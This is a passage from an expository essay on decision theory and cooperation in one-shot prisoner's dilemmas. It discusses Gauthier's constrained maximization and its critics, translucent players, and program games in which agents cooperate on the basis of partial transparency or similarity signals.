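p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The term (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. It is a minimum that p/q must exceed however common constrained maximizers are. The other term reflects the danger of being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. With the running payoffs, the condition is

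p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r) = 1 + 1/(2r)

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |

For example, suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and they recognize each other 80% of the time. If straightforward maximizers fool them 30% of the time, then with the payoffs used above, a constrained maximizer expects 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 and a straightforward maximizer expects 0.45. If straightforward maximizers fool them 50% of the time, the constrained maximizer expects 0.55 and the straightforward maximizer 0.75. Constrained maximizers therefore need to be more than slightly better than chance at telling the two types apart, because p/q must always be above 1.5.

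Gauthier leaves out one kind of mistake, in which a constrained maximizer takes another for a straightforward maximizer and defects while the other cooperates. Suppose that when two constrained maximizers meet, each has probability s of being the only one to make this mistake. Each then gets 3 with probability s and −1 with probability s, which adds rs(3 − 1) = 2rs to the expected payoff of being a constrained maximizer. Leaving out the mistake therefore understates Gauthier's case with these payoffs, but it would overstate his case if mutual defection were worth more than 1/2 on his scale.

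A more serious objection concerns r, which the calculation treats as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this suits only a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational actors must each choose a disposition, he finds that both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. The formula already shows part of the difficulty. If p/q is 4, constrained maximization is the better choice only when r is above 1/6. In a population of straightforward maximizers, the first person to become a constrained maximizer would gain nothing from cooperation and would sometimes be exploited. Universal straightforward maximization is therefore stable, just as a pair of DefectBots is.

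Sobel also considers an agent who thinks that other people's dispositions are not independent of her own. If they will imitate her, her choice affects r, and CDT takes that into account. If they merely think as she does, she is like the programmers whose choices are correlated, and only EDT or FDT would count this similarity in favor of the cooperative disposition.

### A disposition compared with a program

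A constrained maximizer resembles a programmer who submits FairBot. Both choose a conditional rule, and both benefit because others respond to the rule.

| | Submitted program | Disposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can others read it?** | Yes, the opponent's program receives the code | Partly, and people can fake it |
| **Does it bind?** | Yes, nobody chooses again | Disputed, since the person still has to act |
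| **Does it respond to the other's?** | CliqueBot and FairBot do | A constrained maximizer's does |

Choosing a disposition affects the outcome causally, just as choosing a program does. In Gauthier's formulas, r has the same value whichever disposition the agent picks. Her choice matters because others can detect her disposition and act differently as a result. A follower of CDT who can choose her disposition before anyone assesses it should therefore choose as Gauthier recommends whenever his condition holds.

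Gauthier calls becoming a conditional cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist", because from then on she will sometimes pass up a larger payoff.

The comparison with source code is weakest on whether a disposition binds the person's later action. Someone who reads FairBot's code sees the program that will act, whereas a person whose character has been judged still has a decision to make. By then the other player may already have decided to cooperate, and the person faces the same timing problem as an agent whose source code the opponent has already read.

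Gauthier held that the constrained maximizer cooperates voluntarily, and that it is rational for her to do so at the moment she acts. He could have made the weaker claim that her disposition works like a program and simply makes her cooperate, which would have secured cooperation by ordinary causal means.

### Does a rational disposition make the act rational?

Gauthier's argument for this depends on the principle that if a fully rational person's "dispositions to choose are rational then surely her choices are also rational". Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle because, on this view, acts inherit their rationality from the disposition behind them.

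Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker puzzle, rejects the principle. As Darwall explains, Parfit thinks that a theory of rational conduct gives people an aim, such as making their own lives go as well as possible. They can use it to assess each act, including acquiring a disposition. The theory may therefore require someone to make herself disposed to act irrationally. Like MacAskill, Parfit sees no contradiction in this.

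Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, gives a case in which the principle looks plainly false. Two transparent people are on a desert island. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, so that he can enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. It was rational for her to acquire her disposition. If that makes it rational to act on it, she should refuse to give him the coconut, even though he will then kill them both.

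Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but Parfit reports that he later revised the principle. Roughly, his later view was that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still ends up better off than if she had never had the disposition. On this view, the islander should hand over the coconut, since even slavery is better than death. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma still passes the test, because the constrained maximizer gets 2 and would have got 0 as a known straightforward maximizer. A critic can reply that, once the other player has cooperated, the relevant comparison is between the 2 she gets by cooperating and the 3 she would get by defecting.

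Sobel also rejects the idea that a disposition to choose is rational whenever having it benefits the agent. He compares dispositions to desires. Suppose someone is sure that only people who don't want wealth get it. Wanting wealth is then bad for her, but however long she reflects, she may still want it for what it is and what it makes possible. He concludes that whether a desire is rational is a separate question from whether it is rational to cultivate it. Holly Smith, another critic of Gauthier, likewise denies that a good reason for adopting a disposition is a good reason for acting on it.

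*Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) argues that Gauthier's account fails on its own terms. If the disposition is a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion acquired by hypnosis, it can guarantee that the agent will cooperate, but only by forcing her to act against what she prefers at the time. MacIntosh says that she has then rationally arranged to behave irrationally. If the disposition is instead a new preference for cooperating with people like herself, she cooperates voluntarily, but she is maximizing according to her new preferences and is not constrained. This conflicts with Gauthier's claim that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

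MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, adds that the Inheritance Principle gives conflicting advice when an agent could change her disposition more than once:

1. Before the other player assesses her, the best disposition to adopt is the cooperative one.
2. The other player sees it and cooperates.
3. The cooperative disposition can now have only one further effect, which is to make her give up 1.
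4. So the best disposition to adopt at this point is the disposition to defect.
5. If it is rational to act on any disposition that was the best one to adopt, it is now rational to defect.

Gauthier might answer that an agent who was going to change in this way would never have won the other player's cooperation, so the best disposition overall is one that she will keep. MacIntosh replies that "overall" has to mean from now on. Before the other player chooses, the best disposition from then on is to cooperate, but afterwards it is to defect. If her disposition is irrevocable, she will cooperate and do well, but the principle will require her to change it, which is impossible.

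Darwall thinks the quarrel comes from a disagreement about where a theory of rationality should begin. Parfit begins with an aim and judges both acts and people by how well they serve it. Gauthier's principle makes better sense if one begins with an ideal of the rational person, as Immanuel Kant did for morality, and derives rational acts from that. But Gauthier prefers constrained maximizers because they get higher payoffs. If payoffs make a disposition rational, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also use them to judge acts directly.

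This dispute matters only for the stronger claim that it is rational for a person to cooperate while still free to defect. A programmer who submits FairBot doesn't need the principle that if a program is rational to submit, its move is rational too, because the program makes no rational choice when it moves.

### New preferences and resolute plans

MacIntosh thinks ordinary maximizing rationality can support cooperation if people can change what they want. Suppose two players each acquire a preference for cooperating with anyone who shares that preference, and satisfying it is worth 1.5 to them. When they meet, cooperating is worth 3.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while defecting is still worth 3 and 0, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Any value above 1 would be enough, because defecting gains only 1 in the original game.

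This resembles Schwarz's suggestion that agents should change their desires and keep CDT. A player with the new preference no longer wants to defect, so no mechanism is needed to bind them. But the players are then not in a prisoner's dilemma when they act, because they have used one causal choice, the change of preferences, to avoid it.

McClennen defends Gauthier's conclusion with his theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because she adopted it, even though she would rank the options differently if she had no plan. If two agents know that both are resolute, each can plan to cooperate if the other does, and each will follow through.

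On this view, the resolute agent does not act against her preferences either. She prefers cooperating when the time comes, because her preferences among actions depend on the plan she has made. She no longer ranks actions only by their separate outcomes, where a payoff of 3 always beats a payoff of 2. McClennen therefore thinks "constrained maximizer" may be a misleading name for her.

He admits that most theorists regard preferences that shift with context as a defect, and psychologists have documented many that do seem irrational. But he thinks some are useful, and that their usefulness makes them rational. Sobel's example of the desire for wealth challenges that inference. A defender of CDT can also ask why a plan should matter once it has had its effect. McClennen answers that people who can keep to their plans do better by their own standards than people who can't, and he means this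 as a claim about each individual, not about the group.

Resolute choice covers fewer cases than FDT. A resolute agent that made its plan on Monday would cooperate with the Tuesday reader from the earlier example without first replacing its decision rule. But unlike an FDT agent, it would defect against the Sunday reader.

According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006), from 1993 on Gauthier no longer defended several parts of his book, and he rebuilt his theory around McClennen's idea. He also came to think that he should have started from an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if she can trust the other to do so. He kept the book's idea that a fully rational person can reflect on her own standard of deliberation and change it. If so, someone who gives up straightforward maximization isn't being irrational when she later cooperates,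 because she has rationally adopted a different standard.

Uzan-Milofsky doubts that such a calculation would change people. She thinks most people will follow their own interest when it conflicts with the common one, and that Gauthier's idea of a "fully rational" person already includes the impartiality he was trying to derive.

### Danielson's programmed agents

A constrained maximizer's rule is also circular. She cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate, and the other player's decision depends in the same way on hers. As with two copies of Glass's Mirror, the rule alone doesn't determine whether two such people both cooperate or both defect. Gauthier assumes that they will cooperate once they recognize each other.

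Anatol Rapoport had raised this difficulty in 1967. He wrote that if both players may choose the move they expect the other to make, a referee can't determine what happens when they meet. Danielson answered by writing the players as computer programs. If the programs run and return a move, their rules must be coherent.

He used Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules that other rules can inspect. One of his agents follows a rule called Selfsame Co-operation. Suppose Al and Betty both follow it. Al cooperates with Betty if her program contains the rule "cooperate with Al if he is committed to this same principle with me", and Betty checks for the corresponding rule in Al's program. Each only checks whether the rule is there, without having to work out what the other will do, so the check ends after one step.

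This is effectively source-code cooperation, and it appeared in the same year as Howard's MIRROR. It is less demanding than MIRROR because the agents' programs can differ as long as they share one rule. But like CliqueBot, an agent of this kind will defect against cooperative agents that follow a different principle.

Danielson preferred another agent for the one-shot dilemma, the reciprocal cooperator, which he adapted from the work of the game theorist Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote MIRROR). This agent cooperates only when the other agent's cooperation depends on its own. It therefore cooperates with conditional cooperators and exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. The table gives the payoff to the agent on the left when all agents are transparent.

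| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against each of these four agents, and better against the unconditional cooperator. The reciprocal cooperator corresponds to PrudentBot and the conditional cooperator to FairBot. In a population with 40% conditional cooperators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 40% unconditional defectors, a reciprocal cooperator averages 1.4, a conditional cooperator 1.2 and an unconditional defector 0.6.

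This is awkward for a theory that was supposed to derive morality from self-interest. Gauthier recommends whichever disposition benefits its owner most, and here that disposition exploits the most trusting people. MacIntosh describes Gauthier's own disposition in much the same way, saying that the best one makes its owner cooperate only when this wins the other party's cooperation, and leaves her free to defect otherwise.

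The advantage depends on which other agents are around. An agent following Selfsame Co-operation would defect against a reciprocal cooperator. Danielson noted that the biologist John Maynard Smith had proposed a similarly strict rule for stable societies. Under that rule, members treat anyone who won't help punish defectors as a defector. Danielson acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the reciprocal cooperator against the devious programs that a tournament would attract, and invited readers to enter one. He thought tournaments could also show how the agents would fare when only partly transparent.

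### Can people see each other's dispositions?

Danielson's agents can inspect each other's rules because he wrote them that way. Gauthier has to assume that people have some comparable ability. Ken Binmore (2006) calls this assumption the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He attributes it to Gauthier and to the economist Robert Frank, who argued in *Passions within Reason* that people give away their dispositions through involuntary facial expressions and other signs. According to Binmore, Charles Darwin considered this idea at length in his book on the expression of emotions and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do.

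The main difficulty is that untrustworthy people also benefit from looking trustworthy. A straightforward maximizer who can look like a constrained maximizer gets 3 from those he fools, more than honest cooperators get from each other. If people can learn to fake the signs of trustworthiness, q will rise until Gauthier's condition fails. With p = 0.9 and half the population constrained, it fails when q reaches 0.45.

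Gauthier grants that pretending could sometimes be the best policy, but replies that nobody has shown that it must always be. Others may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. He also expects constrained maximizers to work at reading other people and at making themselves readable, since they have so much to gain from both. But straightforward maximizers have just as clear a reason to work at deception. We can use the formula to calculate how good detection must be, but not to find out whether people are that good at it.

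In a program game, the rules provide the visibility that Binmore doubts. The opponent reads the same code that runs, so a program can't look like FairBot and behave differently. A model of human players needs a weaker assumption. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) assume only that others may notice when a player switches strategies, for instance by sensing his guilt as he decides to defect.

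## How much must be visible: partial detection and partial transparency

Gauthier's constrained maximizers detect a lasting trait of character, whereas translucent players detect a change of plan. Halpern and Pass (2013) introduced translucent players in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* with an example of two large firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small gain and being sued brings a large loss, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board first, and the decision may leak. A firm that expects its rival to hear of a planned lawsuit and sue in return may do better by not suing. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain by spying on each other.

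### When a change of plan may be noticed

Capraro and Halpern describe a player by two beliefs. He intends to cooperate, and he thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β. He also thinks that if he switches to defecting, the other player will notice with probability α and defect in response. There are then three possibilities:

| The other player | Probability | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from switching to defection |
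| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates, and would miss a switch | (1 − α)β | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperates, but would notice a switch and defect | αβ | 2 | 0 |
| Defects in any case | 1 − β | −1 | 0 |

The expected payoffs are

EU(cooperate) = 2β − (1 − β) = 3β − 1

EU(switch) = 3(1 − α)β = 3β − 3αβ

Cooperating instead of switching to defection lowers the player's payoff by 1 for certain and prevents a loss of 3 with probability αβ, where α is the chance that the other player would notice the switch and β is the chance that the other player intends to cooperate. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when αβ ≥ 1/3. If the player is sure that the other intends to cooperate, a 1 in 3 chance of being noticed is enough. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.5, he expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.2 from switching. If β is below 1/3, he should defect even if the other player would certainly notice.

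Capraro and Halpern state the condition more generally. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, it is rational when αβb ≥ c. In the running example, b = 3 and c = 1.

In this model, only switching from cooperation to defection can give a player away, so a player who intended to defect all along goes undetected. He expects 3β, which is 1 more than the cooperator expects. The condition therefore explains why someone who already intends to cooperate should go through with it, but not why he should form that intention. Capraro and Halpern treat cooperation as people's default, and they cite experiments in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait. The firms differ because a firm's decision to sue can leak even if it never planned anything else.

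Halpern and Pass also ask what rational players could do if they might hold any beliefs about how others would respond to a switch. They conclude that a strategy is certain to be irrational only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 0, so this test doesn't rule out cooperation. It doesn't rule out defection either. If players instead believe that nobody else would react to a switch, the usual results of game theory hold, and they defect.

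The same freedom makes Capraro and Halpern's translucent equilibrium permissive, like the weaker version of embedded equilibrium. Players must be right about how often others cooperate, but they may believe anything about what would happen if they switched. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. Cooperating with someone who is certain to defect does not, because the cooperator gets −1 and would get at least 0 by switching.

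### Is this causal reasoning?

The three rows of the table are dependency hypotheses, and their probabilities are the same whichever act the player considers. A follower of CDT can therefore use the calculation unchanged, provided that switching would cause the signal. For example, her expression or a leaked memo might reveal her decision to defect in time for the other player to change his move. His choice then depends causally on hers, so the usual dominance argument for defecting fails in the same way as the student's argument against studying.

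This is also a case where CDT can recommend cooperating at the moment of action. A translucent player may be free to defect, unlike a programmer, who has to hand her move to a program, or a constrained maximizer, who needs a disposition that will hold. The translucent player cooperates because the other player can still respond. If she can wait until he has moved, α falls to 0 and CDT recommends defecting.

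The same numbers can also describe a player who has no influence on the other. Suppose two people who think alike sit in sealed rooms, and each believes that they will make the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. If one cooperates, the probability that the other does is p, and if she defects, it is 1 − p. In Capraro and Halpern's terms, β = p and (1 − α)β = 1 − p, so αβ = 2p − 1. The condition αβ ≥ 1/3 then becomes p ≥ 2/3, which is EDT's threshold in the twin dilemma. But no signal passes between the rooms, so α here measures how strongly one player's decision to defect indicates that the other will defect. CDT therefore sets α to 0 and recommends defecting.

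Some real signals fall between these two cases. Halpern and Pass mention that people's pupils widen when they deceive. Suppose a player's pupils widen whenever he is tempted to defect, whether or not he gives in, and the other player looks at his eyes before the first has decided. Giving in is then evidence that the other player saw widened pupils, but resisting would not change what the other player saw. This has the structure of the smoking lesion case, and CDT again recommends defecting. Whether a signal gives a player a causal reason to cooperate depends on whether the signal would have been different if he had overruled his inclination.

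Halpern and Pass's formal definitions don't settle which kind of case they describe. For each possible switch, a function specifies the state of the world that would result after everyone has reacted to everyone else, but the switch doesn't have to cause those reactions. Halpern and Pass tell causal stories about leaks and visible guilt, yet they say the closest work to theirs is probably the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's theory of dependency equilibria, in which a player has a separate conditional probability for the other's action given each of her own. EDT uses these probabilities. Capraro and Halpern likewise suggest that their model could formalize "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own thoughts influenced someone else's while knowing that they don't.

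A more literal model would include the leaks as moves in the game. Halpern and Pass explain why they avoided this. A player who hears a leak may change her plan, that change may leak too, and this can continue indefinitely. It also becomes unclear what it means to intend an action that one may revise after the next leak.

### What translucency explains about people

Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games with strangers they will never meet. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperate more when the benefit b is larger and less when the cost c is higher. The condition αβb ≥ c predicts this if people's beliefs vary, because a higher ratio of b to c makes cooperation rational for more of them. In one experiment, the benefit was ten times the cost, so αβ only had to reach 0.1, and close to 80% of people cooperated.

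They find a similar condition for the public goods game. Each of N players has a dollar and decides how much to put into a common pot, and every player then receives a share ρ of each dollar in the pot. Contributing the whole dollar is rational when

αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ

If ρ is 0.5, this simplifies to αβ(N − 1) ≥ 1. A player with αβ = 0.25 should contribute in a group of five or more and keep the dollar in a smaller group. Experimenters have indeed found more cooperation in larger groups and when ρ is higher.

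The predictions for price competition are less clear. Several firms each name a price, the cheapest firm makes the sale, and firms that tie share it. In experiments, firms keep prices high less often when there are more of them. The model predicts this for large numbers of firms, since each firm has to trust all the others. But suppose prices can range from 2 to 100. A firm is sure that its rivals intend to charge 100, and it thinks each would notice a price cut with probability 0.45. Against one rival, it expects 0.55 × 99 = 54.45 from charging 99 and 50 from cooperating, so it cuts its price. Against two rivals, it expects about 29.9 from cutting and 33.3 from cooperating, so it cooperates. Adding the second rival leads this firm to cooperate because either rival might notice the cut. The model's prediction for small numbers of firms therefore depends on how beliefs are distributed among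 the players.

The most relevant experiment for the dispute about decision theory is by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. When they told players what the other player had chosen, about 90% defected, compared with 63% when players didn't know. Capraro and Halpern explain that a player who knows the other's move can no longer affect it by revealing his own plans, so α is 0 and he defects. But a follower of EDT would also defect once she knew the other player's choice, as in Oesterheld's story of the postal worker. The experiment fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which of them, if either, describes the people who cooperated.

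Translucency is also hard to apply to the laboratory, because the players were anonymous and used computers, so nobody could see them hesitate. Capraro and Halpern accept this, but they think that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can often tell what they intend, into a setting where those beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". They cite experiments by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. If this is right, the cooperators reasoned causally from a false belief, and someone who knew that α was 0 would have had no causal reason to cooperate.

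Nobody had measured α when Capraro and Halpern wrote, and they hoped experiments would show whether people believe they are translucent at all. They point out that an older model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which players care about total welfare and about the worst-off player, predicts the same patterns in these games. They expect that several factors contribute to cooperation.

### Programs that receive only a belief

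In program games, we can specify exactly what each side sees. Duclaux and colleagues start from a finite list of programs that either player may submit. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of probabilities for the programs the opponent might have submitted. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each submitted program produces in its opponent. If every program produces the same belief, the belief contains no information about which program was submitted. If every belief is certain and correct, the game is the ordinary program game.

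The programs need a way to act on uncertain beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues give each one a caution level between 0 and 1. A program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. Suppose a version of DupocBot receives a belief of 0.7 that its opponent is another DupocBot and 0.3 that it is DefectBot. It cooperates at a caution level of 0.5 and defects at 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can be exploited, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

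#### When programs can change without being noticed

An earlier section mentioned a theorem of theirs about when such signals make no difference. The theorem requires both players to have undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action she might want, she could submit some other program that

- produces the same belief in the opponent's program as the first one did, and
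- takes the action she wants when it receives that belief.

The proof that the outcomes are then those of the original game is short:

1. Take any equilibrium in which nobody randomizes over programs, and suppose the two programs play the actions a and b.
2. Let x be the first player's best reply to b in the original game.
3. She replaces her program with one that looks the same to the opponent's program and plays x.
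4. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b. Her new program also receives the same belief as her old one, because the opponent's program hasn't changed, so it plays x as intended.
5. In equilibrium she can't gain from this replacement, so a must already have been a best reply to b.
6. The same argument applies to the second player, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

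Any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. If each player submits a program that always plays its equilibrium action, the opponent's choice of program affects only her own move, and she has no better one. So mutual defection is an equilibrium however visible the programs are to each other.

Defection is always the best response in the prisoner's dilemma, so a player who can deviate undetectably must defect in equilibrium. One such player is enough to rule out mutual cooperation, even if the other is fully transparent. If that player defects, the other gets −1 by cooperating and could get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so she defects too.

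Testing a program leaves room for undetectable deviations. Suppose an opponent sees how a program behaves on a list of practice inputs but never sees its code. The programmer can then submit a program that cooperates on every practice input and defects on all others. Unless the input in the real game could match one of the practice inputs, the tests give her no reason to submit a program that cooperates in the real game.

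The argument is causal because it depends on what would change if one player submitted a different program while the opponent's stayed fixed. When deviations are undetectable, her choice of what to do has no effect on the opponent's action, so the causal link that distinguished the program game from the twin dilemma is missing. Two programmers who think alike could still treat their choices as evidence about each other, and EDT might recommend that they cooperate. The theorem is about Nash equilibria, so it doesn't cover that reasoning.

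#### How much eight programs have to see

Duclaux and colleagues then calculated how much transparency is needed for cooperation in their library of eight programs. With full transparency, the equilibria fall into the three groups described earlier, and the fully cooperative ones all rely on DupocBot. For example, if a player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3, an opposing DefectBot gets 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is no more than a cooperator gets. If the probability of DupocBot were any lower, DefectBot would do better than a cooperator.

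To vary transparency, they made beliefs about the opponent concentrate on programs that resemble the one it submitted. They measured resemblance in two ways. Behavioral signals count how many of the eight opponents the two programs treat differently. Syntactic signals count the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

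The table shows the lowest transparency level, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution level | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is sudden. With behavioral signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at 0.48 and every higher level. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations at each transparency level. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioral transparency.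 In those ranges the mix of programs kept cycling, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

The bottom row of the table follows from the design of the signals. Below full transparency, every belief gives some probability to each of the eight programs, including DefectBot. A DupocBot with a caution level of 1 must be certain that it faces a program it would cooperate with, so it always defects in these cases. If the signals sometimes ruled out DefectBot completely, this DupocBot might be certain without full transparency.

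The two columns also show that cooperation depends on more than the amount of information. Syntactic signals support cooperation at lower transparency levels than behavioral signals when programs are less cautious, but at higher levels when programs are more cautious. The theorem implies a more extreme example. Suppose there are eight programs in four pairs, and the members of each pair always make opposite moves when they receive the same belief. A signal reveals which pair the opponent's program belongs to, but not which member it is. It removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the transparency level is 0.67. Yet either player can reverse her program's move without changing the signal, so the only equilibrium without randomizing is mutual defection.

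The thresholds are therefore specific to these eight programs and these two kinds of signal. They also depend on the open problem about proof lengths that left PrudentBot's behavior uncertain. The outcomes of two pairings in the library, both involving DupocBot, depend on whether certain proofs fit within the length limit, and the table assumes that they don't. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and then return.

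DupocBot's success survives most changes to the list of programs. The hardest test was a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so DefectBot can exploit it while DupocBot gets nothing from it. When Duclaux and colleagues added this program and a similar one aimed at CupodBot, under full transparency, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image brought the share back to 100%, because the hostile program cooperates with CIMCIC.

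### Programs that see only how similar they are

A signal can be much simpler than a list of probabilities. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues study games in which each player submits a policy that chooses an action based on a single number, which measures how different the two policies are. The number might come from a trusted mediator, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code base.

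Their main example uses the running payoffs with 1 added to each. A policy consists of a threshold, and it cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than the threshold. For thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, the perceived difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z

where Z is random noise, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and drawn separately for each policy. If both players submit a threshold of 1, each policy perceives a difference of at most 1, so both always cooperate and get 2.

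Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The real difference is now 0.2. Her policy cooperates only if 0.2 + Z is at most 0.8, which has probability 0.6. The opponent's policy cooperates if 0.2 + Z is at most 1, which has probability 0.8. Her expected payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8, so she has lost 0.2. Lowering the threshold by a small amount δ reduces her own probability of cooperating by 2δ, which raises her payoff by 2δ, but it also reduces the opponent's by δ, which lowers her payoff by 3δ. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because her policy still always cooperates and the opponent's cooperates less. If she lowers it to 0 or below, neither policy ever cooperates and she gets 0.

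Suppose cooperating gives the other player b and takes 1 from the cooperator. This works only if b is at least 2, because lowering the threshold by δ saves a player 2δ but loses them bδ. The prisoner's dilemma itself only requires b to be greater than 1. There are also less cooperative equilibria. Any threshold θ between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both players submit it, and each then cooperates with probability θ. Two players with thresholds of 0.5 get 1 each.

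With a suitable measure of difference, such games can produce the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's theorem gives for programs that read each other's full code, even when the signal has only two values. If the signal is always the same, the equilibria are those of the original game, as the theorem about undetectable deviations suggests.

Natural measures of similarity allow fewer outcomes, which Oesterheld and colleagues see as an advantage. In Tennenholtz's game, one equilibrium gives the players 0.5 and 2.5, and it isn't obvious how they would choose between that and 2 each. Policies that treat each other very differently can't be very similar. In symmetric games like this one, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets certain conditions, such as assigning the lowest differences to exact copies.

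Learners have trouble finding these equilibria, so Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each neural network to cooperate with copies of itself and to respond as profitably as possible to randomly generated policies. Networks pretrained this way then found equilibria with partial cooperation.

A policy that cooperates with near-copies behaves much like a follower of EDT, who cooperates with players similar enough to her. But the player who submits the policy has a causal reason to submit it. In the threshold example, she holds the opponent's threshold fixed at 1. Submitting 1 rather than 0 changes the number that the opponent's policy receives, and so changes its action. The policies must be similar, but the players need not reason similarly. Meulemans and colleagues build on this line of work, but their embedded agents use similarity as evidence instead.

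The causal reason to cooperate applies when a player chooses a policy, before anyone measures it. An agent that sees the similarity score and then chooses freely is in the same position as one whose code the opponent has already read, and CDT recommends that it defect. The similarity measure must therefore include how each policy responds to the score. If it checked only whether two agents came from the same code base, a designer could take the shared code and add one instruction to defect against anything that looks like a near-copy. Her agent's similarity score would not change, so the opponent's policy would cooperate with it and get −1.
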